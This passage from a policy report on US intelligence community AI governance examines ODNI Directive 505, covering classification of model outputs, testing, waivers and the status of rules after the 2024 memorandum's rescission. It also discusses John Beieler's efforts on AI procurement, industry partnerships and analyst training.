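If the answer is yes, every summary is Top Secret by default, even a summary of a Secret report that has nothing to do with the other ten. Each summary also carries the most restrictive handling markings of any material the model has been given. The agency must run the model on computers approved for Top Secret data, and analysts with only a Secret clearance cannot read its output. Staff may apply a lower marking to a particular summary only if established classification guidance justifies it. If the answer is no, staff classify each summary as they would one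 written by a person.

Ten reports could therefore keep many of the intended readers from using the model. Since the agency can't reliably remove those reports from the model after training, it would do better to leave them out of the training data or build a second model for people with the higher clearance.

If the chief AI officer decides by too strict a standard, ordinary summaries would be hard to share, but too lax a standard could expose secrets to people without the right clearance. Directive 505 contains no test and instead calls for the IC Chief AI Officer to develop best practices or other guidelines. Membership inference and model inversion, the attacks that interested Beieler at IARPA, would be obvious ones to try, but even if they failed, a better attack might succeed.

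### Did the directive match Beieler's description?

The signed directive covers all four subjects that Beieler listed, and it is high-level, as he had promised in May. Agencies must test their models, but the directive sets no minimum score or fixed interval, and the agencies audit themselves. The 2023 law had suggested conditions for retraining or retiring a model, but the directive contains none. The directive was also supposed to produce a common vocabulary, but AI is the only term it defines at any length.

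The directive is much more exact about reporting. Besides the 30 days' notice of harmful changes, it gives agencies 15 days to report the appointment of a new chief AI officer. It leaves most of the technical substance for the IC Chief AI Officer to settle later, including the contents of the registry and the guidance on US person information.

There was a good reason for this, since detailed tests written in 2024 would have become outdated, given how much models have improved. But if each agency chooses its own tests, the directive will do little about the inconsistency it was meant to end, and an entry in a shared registry is less useful to a second agency that has to repeat all the testing. The directive also does little to address Beieler's complaint, in July 2024, that there was no consistent way to compare models.

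Congress has addressed that complaint more directly. By April 2026 the law also required the IC Chief AI Officer, or another official the Director chooses, to set testing standards that are proportionate to risk. These must include benchmarks for common tasks such as machine translation and recognising objects in images.

### Restricted uses and waivers

Directive 505 relied on two White House documents for its firmest limits on AI. Both came out a month after Beieler left. The first was the 2024 Memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It warned that the country would risk losing ground to competitors if the government did not adopt AI with "responsible speed", and that misuse of AI could facilitate human rights abuses. The second was its companion, the AI Framework. EPIC's *White House Publishes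 National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) summarises the Framework's three parts: a list of prohibited uses, a list of high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and minimum practices for managing risk.

Directive 505 adopted these lists indirectly, by requiring the IC Chief AI Officer to write a risk management framework for the whole community that incorporated them "at a minimum". The officer could add further restrictions. This part of the directive applies more broadly than the rest, covering even a free public chatbot that an agency uses without modification.

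An agency can itself waive the minimum practices, for example if a crisis breaks out and it wants to put a model to a high-impact use before finishing one of the required checks. It then has three days to report the waiver to the IC Chief AI Officer, who must make it available to ODNI's civil liberties officer. The same deadline applies to renewals. The waiver clause covers only the minimum practices, so an agency cannot use it to permit a prohibited use.

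Agencies sometimes need to act within hours, and they might ignore a rule that allowed no exceptions. The weakness is that the agency that wants a waiver also grants it. ODNI's officials hear about the waiver afterward, and the directive gives them no explicit power to cancel it. It also doesn't require anyone to publish waivers or the number granted. The civil liberties officer must report on AI oversight at least once a year, but that report goes to the Director of National Intelligence, so outsiders cannot tell how often agencies have waived the practices.

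### What is in force in December 2026

The directive has outlasted the Memorandum on which it drew.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Law of December 2023 | Still requires common policies and a yearly review of them |
| 2024 Memorandum | President Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 |
| AI Framework | Very probably fell with the Memorandum |
| Directive 505 | On ODNI's list of directives in July 2026 |
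| New policy on AI in national security systems | Due by 3 September 2026; no version appears to be public |

The first change came soon after President Trump took office in January 2025. ODNI made what it called technical amendments to Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, to reflect presidential orders that ended the government's diversity programmes. Under the version Haines signed, the IC's diversity chief helped to deal with biased AI and ensure compliance with anti-discrimination law. The amended version drops that role but keeps the ban on unlawful discriminatory bias.

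The end of the Memorandum had been widely expected. A week before the 2024 election, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, predicted in Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* that a Trump administration would "just pull the plug". About 19 months later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 Memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the AI Framework, but that phrase probably covers it, since the Framework was the Memorandum's companion document.

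This leaves the status of Directive 505 partly unclear. Its legal authority comes from acts of Congress and Executive Order 12333, so the rescission did not automatically cancel it. The rules on registration, notice, labelling and classification make sense without the Memorandum, but the rules on impact assessments and restricted uses refer to it directly. One reading is that any limits already written into the IC's own risk framework still bind the agencies until ODNI changes them. Another is that a reference to a rescinded document no longer requires anything. The new memorandum orders intelligence agencies to update their policies once the replacement guidance is out, which should settle the question. Beieler wanted rules that would survive a change of government, and so far the ordinary management rules have survived better than the limits taken from a president's memorandum.

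Officials and critics disagree about how much protection has been lost. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) argues that the old Memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates", and calls civil liberties and constitutional protections "non-negotiable". EPIC, a privacy group, replies that the new memorandum pays "lip service" to these rights and tells agencies little about how to protect them. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when the law also protects many noncitizens in the United States. Directive 505 uses the broader category of US persons.

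Two former officials are less alarmed in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires speed and safeguards together. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change", since both presidents' memoranda hold people in the chain of command accountable for AI. But he doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry out the policy.

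EPIC has the stronger argument about the published text. The new memorandum bans unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor speech, but it lacks anything like the Framework's list of high-impact uses and required checks. The missing governance policy might supply one. The memorandum is more promising on testing. It gave the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standardised methods for evaluating AI in national security. That deadline passed in early October 2026. Shared methods would come closer to what Beieler wanted than anything in Directive 505.

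In March 2026, ODNI was also developing a policy framework and standards to speed up the adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other tools, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). This work is part of a broader modernisation programme, whose first-year results appear in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026). It is unclear how the new framework would fit with the risk framework that Directive 505 requires.

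Allison Curran, an analytical chemist who has also worked on technology policy at the White House, now holds Beieler's old post. ODNI's *Leadership* lists her as the IC's Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer and chair of the council. Like Beieler, she also has other jobs, as ODNI's science and technology director and its deputy director for policy and capabilities. ODNI does not say when she took over, or whether anyone held the post between them. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that her superior, Jay Clayton, became Director of National Intelligence in August 2026 and also took charge of the White House's AI portfolio in October.

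In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Some agencies were still using "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The intelligence agencies' own pages are inconsistent. The 2020 ethics principles now also appear online as "Principles of Super Intelligence Ethics", but Curran's official title still contained "Artificial" at the end of November.

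## Beieler on buying AI, working with companies and training staff

Intelligence agencies can struggle to buy AI even when they have written careful rules for it. According to Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis*, companies have the most advanced algorithms and the computing power, while agencies have secret information and long experience of intelligence work. In October 2021, well before he became AI chief, Beieler called for the government to be "a true partner with industry and academia". He was then ODNI's science and technology director.

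### What stands between a company and an agency

A ten-person company with software that spots forged satellite images would first have to learn that an intelligence agency wants it, and the requirement may be classified. It would then have to win a contract, usually under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's long and detailed purchasing rules. If the work involves secrets, its staff would need security clearances and a secure room. Setting one up can take several years, which ARLIS (2025) calls "a major barrier to small businesses". Finally, the software would need official approval to run on a classified network. A large defence contractor probably already has the rooms, cleared staff and lawyers.

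Beieler's first remedy dealt with the secret requirements. He told a geospatial intelligence conference in St. Louis that ODNI's priorities were in documents "created at a pretty high level of classification" and that his office was preparing unclassified versions, SpaceNews (2021) reported. To set the priorities, ODNI had asked the officials who manage intelligence on each region or subject which of their needs were unmet. They named hundreds, which ODNI compared with the budget. It then assessed how likely an agency was to need each missing capability and how much its work would suffer without it.

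This also meant giving things up. In Trajectory Magazine's *‘Finding Joy’ and Strategic Advantage in the IC* (2021), Beieler compared the IC to a cluttered house in need of Marie Kondo, the tidying consultant who tells people to keep only what brings them joy. He said people have a "weird aversion to getting rid of things".

The result was the "investment landscape" for fiscal years 2022 to 2026, which updated an earlier list for 2015 to 2019. ODNI released the unclassified version in the first half of 2022, according to FedTech's *How Will the Intelligence Community Invest in IT Moving Forward?* (2022). ODNI also issued the document at the Secret and Top Secret levels. It sorts needs by who is best placed to meet them.

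| Category | Who would deal with the need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Analysts and toolmakers across the IC | Reduce the bias that machine learning introduces |
| One | One programme manager | Understand civilian technologies that could also serve weapons programmes |
| Two | Several programme managers | Spot unusual early signs that a state is becoming unstable |
| Three | The wider government or outside partners | Combine, analyse and share financial data |

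The previous edition had assigned needs to the managers of intelligence disciplines, such as satellite imagery or intercepted communications. The new one assigned them to programme managers, who control budgets and staff, so a company with a solution would be more likely to reach someone who could pay for it. The landscape doesn't prescribe technologies, in the hope that outsiders will suggest approaches the agencies haven't thought of.

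But most of the published needs are a single line long. The satellite-image company would find an entry for "analytic capabilities to quickly identify deception techniques", which shows that somebody is interested but not what kind of deception, in what data, or how quickly. Another entry lists better high-performance computing with no further detail. Beieler had accepted in St. Louis that an unclassified list would lose detail, since the aim was to reach as many people as possible. A company could use such a list to start a conversation but would be unwise to design a product around it.

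The landscape also aged quickly. It came out months before ChatGPT, and its breakdown of AI lists "summarization engines" and "human language technology" but not generative AI. In his April 2024 keynote, Beieler said, "We can't always identify where we'll be two years from now", and argued for enough flexibility at the top to change direction.

### Contracts and the Defense Innovation Unit

Beieler's second remedy was to make purchasing easier. He called contracts under the federal regulation the "bread and butter" of government purchasing, but wanted ODNI to have two alternatives. Agencies can use an "other transaction" agreement to pay for something like a prototype without following the whole regulation. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, the two sides work together and no money changes hands.

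The Defense Department already used such arrangements widely, but an official at the conference said intelligence agencies had been wary of them, according to Breaking Defense's *To Advance GEOINT Research, Intel Community Seeks Help Outside Government* (2021). The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) was an exception and used other transactions to buy prototypes from small firms. By April 2024, Beieler was saying the IC was updating its procurement policies to move quickly with companies of any size, ClearanceJobs (2024) reported. The report gives no details of the changes.

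The third remedy was to work with people who already knew how to buy from technology companies. On 10 March 2024, ODNI signed an agreement with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing commercial technology into the military. The signing took place at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, during a panel that Beieler led with DIU's director, Doug Beck. The two organisations agreed to use their expertise, resources and networks to identify useful technology, coordinate what they asked of industry, and speed up deployment. For instance, if military and intelligence buyers both want a tool for searching foreign news, a joint request gives a company a bigger market and saves it from selling the same thing twice.

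It is hard to tell what the agreement achieved. The announcement by the Defense Innovation Unit (2024) gives no budget, targets or deadlines. It lists projects with the IC on open-source intelligence, supply chains and autonomous surveillance at sea, but these were already under way, so they can't count as results of the agreement. No later results seem to have been published. The connection did outlast Beieler's time in government, as INSA's *Spring Symposium* (2025) lists a speaker who was DIU's "Intelligence Community Lead" in April 2025.

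Buying has probably become faster since. At a summit in August 2026, a panel that included the CIA's chief procurement officer discussed the agency's work to cut purchasing time to about six months, according to INSA (2026). The speakers also favoured buying technology "as a service", where an agency pays for continuing access and gets new versions as they appear. That suits AI, since a model can be out of date six months after an agency first asks for it. The NGA is also moving away from large, rigid programmes, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. Many officials wanted the same changes, so it is impossible to say how much of this goes back to Beieler.

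None of his three remedies did much about the last step, approval for classified networks, and speakers at the 2026 summit were still asking for ways to automate it. Directive 505 doesn't make approval quicker. It restricts which computers can run a model and requires agencies to consult their AI chiefs during approval when necessary for compliance. The consultation is a sensible precaution, but it gives a small company one more office to satisfy.

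### "More than just buying the widget"

In the April keynote, Beieler said working with industry was "more than just buying the widget", and that agencies should work with companies on more of the process. He thought closer collaboration would help agencies understand AI and set the right limits on its use.

Unlike a widget, a language model needs more work after delivery. An intelligence agency has to find out where the model fails, adapt it to the agency's own reports, and check it again whenever the supplier changes it. The agency can do some of this alone, but it will often need to know things that only the supplier knows, such as what was in the training data. As Just Security points out, analysts need to understand a model's training data, biases and failure modes, while companies want to protect their intellectual property. In his published remarks, Beieler doesn't explain how much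 a company should have to disclose, or what an agency should do if the company refuses.

Partnership can also put the agencies' data at risk. Just Security lists access to that data, and the chance to train models on it, among the main attractions for companies. But Beieler warns that nobody can reliably remove data from a trained model, so if a company trained a commercial product on an agency's files, the agency might never be able to get them out. The NGA has a more cautious arrangement that lets companies test their systems on a collection of more than 200 terabytes. Testing carries less risk than training, as long as the data stays with the agency and the company does not use it to improve the model.

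A close relationship also doesn't settle who decides how an agency may use a model. The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic in 2026 made that question hard to avoid, and Beieler did not answer it in his remarks from 2021 to 2024. An agency that has built its daily work around one company's model has the most to lose in a dispute with that company. Agencies can protect themselves by keeping several suppliers, as the CIA was doing in 2024. Press coverage that INSA collected from the August summit includes a report that the NSA wants access to "all" AI models. But each additional supplier brings more models to test and approve, and an agency would probably work less closely with each supplier than Beieler had in mind.

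Directive 505 requires the IC Chief AI Officer to set up procedures for warning other agencies and the Defense Department when an AI system bought from a contractor shows risks to safety, security or civil liberties. Without such warnings, a company could fix a fault for the customer that complained and leave the others to discover it.

### Training analysts and finding new ones

Beieler wanted the IC to train its existing staff as well as recruit new people. In the keynote, he said that analysts should understand their tools, especially the tools' "failure modes", or the particular ways they go wrong. He said that understanding these failures was more important than writing the technology off, which was easy.

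For example, an analyst who knew that Phoenix, Beieler's own event dataset, worked from a list of names could have asked whether a new armed group was on it. Hearing only that Phoenix was fairly accurate would have given the analyst no reason to suspect that it was missing ISIL. Generative AI fails in other ways, such as by inventing a source, so the training has to change with the tools.

Recruitment was harder, because few people with science and engineering degrees work in national security and agencies often poach them from one another, according to ClearanceJobs. Beieler's emphasis on training and new recruits points toward ending this poaching, since an engineer who moves from the NSA to the CIA leaves the IC as a whole no better staffed. However, ClearanceJobs does not quote him on poaching or say that he called for an end to it.

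He also encouraged social science and liberal arts graduates to apply. "We are a human organization", he said, and the IC needed to combine an understanding of people with an understanding of technology. Beieler is a political scientist himself, so he had an obvious reason to believe this. Such graduates are also useful in the kind of work he used to do, since a program that counts coups needs someone who can judge which events are coups. Hiring them does less to relieve the shortage of engineers, who are still needed to build and secure the systems.

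The workforce clause in Directive 505 covers only the training half of this. The IC Chief AI Officer and the IC's head of human resources must work out which AI skills different jobs require, basic ones at a minimum and advanced ones where appropriate, and the head of each agency must ensure that staff have them. Another clause in the directive, *Artificial Intelligence*, which ODNI amended in 2025, makes staff responsible for understanding the appropriate use of each AI system they work with. Neither clause mentions failure modes, and an analyst can know what a tool is for without knowing when to distrust it. The workforce clause also has no deadline, and it leaves out recruitment, the mix of degrees and the competition between agencies for the same people.

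Beieler's advice on training has become more urgent since he gave it. Buyouts and early retirements under the Trump administration have left the agencies with fewer experienced analysts, according to Just Security, which gives this as a reason to use more AI. But experienced analysts are the most likely to notice when a fluent AI summary is wrong. At the August 2026 summit, the heads of intelligence for several military services said that using AI required strong governance and a real understanding of how the systems work.

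### Whether the American lead would last

In August 2024, Beieler told The Washington Times that the United States was ahead in AI. He credited its research laboratories, universities and ability to attract talented people, noting that many AI leaders at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had come from other countries. He also said that government spending provided "very important risk capital" for new technology, and that attempts to copy Silicon Valley elsewhere had failed.

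These are reasons to expect a lead, but they don't show that one exists. Beieler himself said that software can change much faster than manufacturing, that one side might have the advantage one day and the other side the next, and that the country could not rest on its laurels. The advantages he listed could also weaken. Immigrant talent, for example, depends on immigrants being able and willing to come.

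The agencies need companies so much partly because many of the immigrant researchers Beieler admired could not work on secret projects for the CIA, since a security clearance normally requires US citizenship. The agencies benefit from these researchers' work mainly by buying it from companies.

Beieler said that a researcher in an authoritarian country who has to stop a model from saying anything offensive to the government will make slower progress, because this is "a very hard research problem in and of itself". He worried about a similar problem in the US, where an agency might want a guarantee that a model would never reveal some piece of information. How much censorship slows a country down therefore depends on how strict the censors are. The delay could be enormous if they insist on a guarantee, but it may be small if they accept a filter that blocks most of the offending answers, which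 engineers can add after they have built the model.

American companies also restrict what their models say, though usually for different reasons and without the threat of a political penalty. The Washington Times presented Beieler's argument alongside complaints that Google and Meta had suppressed material about Donald Trump, which the companies blamed on technical errors. The comparison is of limited use, because a search engine error is not evidence that researchers are working under political orders. Still, Beieler did not estimate how much delay censorship causes, and a rival could make up for some delay with more money or engineers.

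### What he has said since leaving government

Beieler seems to have said little in public about these subjects since he moved to ARLIS, the University of Maryland's intelligence research laboratory. The main sources are the letters he signs in its annual reports. In the first, he promised more collaboration with universities, companies and government. In the second, published in the *Annual Report 2025* (2026), he describes research to ensure that technology "enhances, not replaces, human judgment and expertise", and praises a programme that prepares students for technical and analytic jobs requiring a clearance. At the August 2026 summit he moderated a panel on the threat quantum computers pose to encryption, but the published summary attributes no opinions to him.

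All of this is consistent with what he said in office, but it is weak evidence that his views have stayed the same. Directors rarely announce a change of mind in the opening letter of an annual report.

At ODNI, Beieler tried to help agencies buy from outside organizations. He now runs one of them, ARLIS, though his message has changed less than his position. ARLIS tests companies' AI tools for the government, including tools based on language models, and describes itself as a "trusted and neutral partner". This is close to what he wanted in July 2024, when he complained that there was no consistent way to compare models. ARLIS is also working on secure rooms that small firms could rent, which would remove an obstacle that his remedies at ODNI had not. He probably did not start that project, since it appears in the report for the year he arrived.

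ARLIS's claim to neutrality is limited because it also develops its own AI tools, including software that helps officials decide which documents to declassify. It may be able to compare two companies' chatbots fairly, but an agency choosing declassification software would need to ask someone else.
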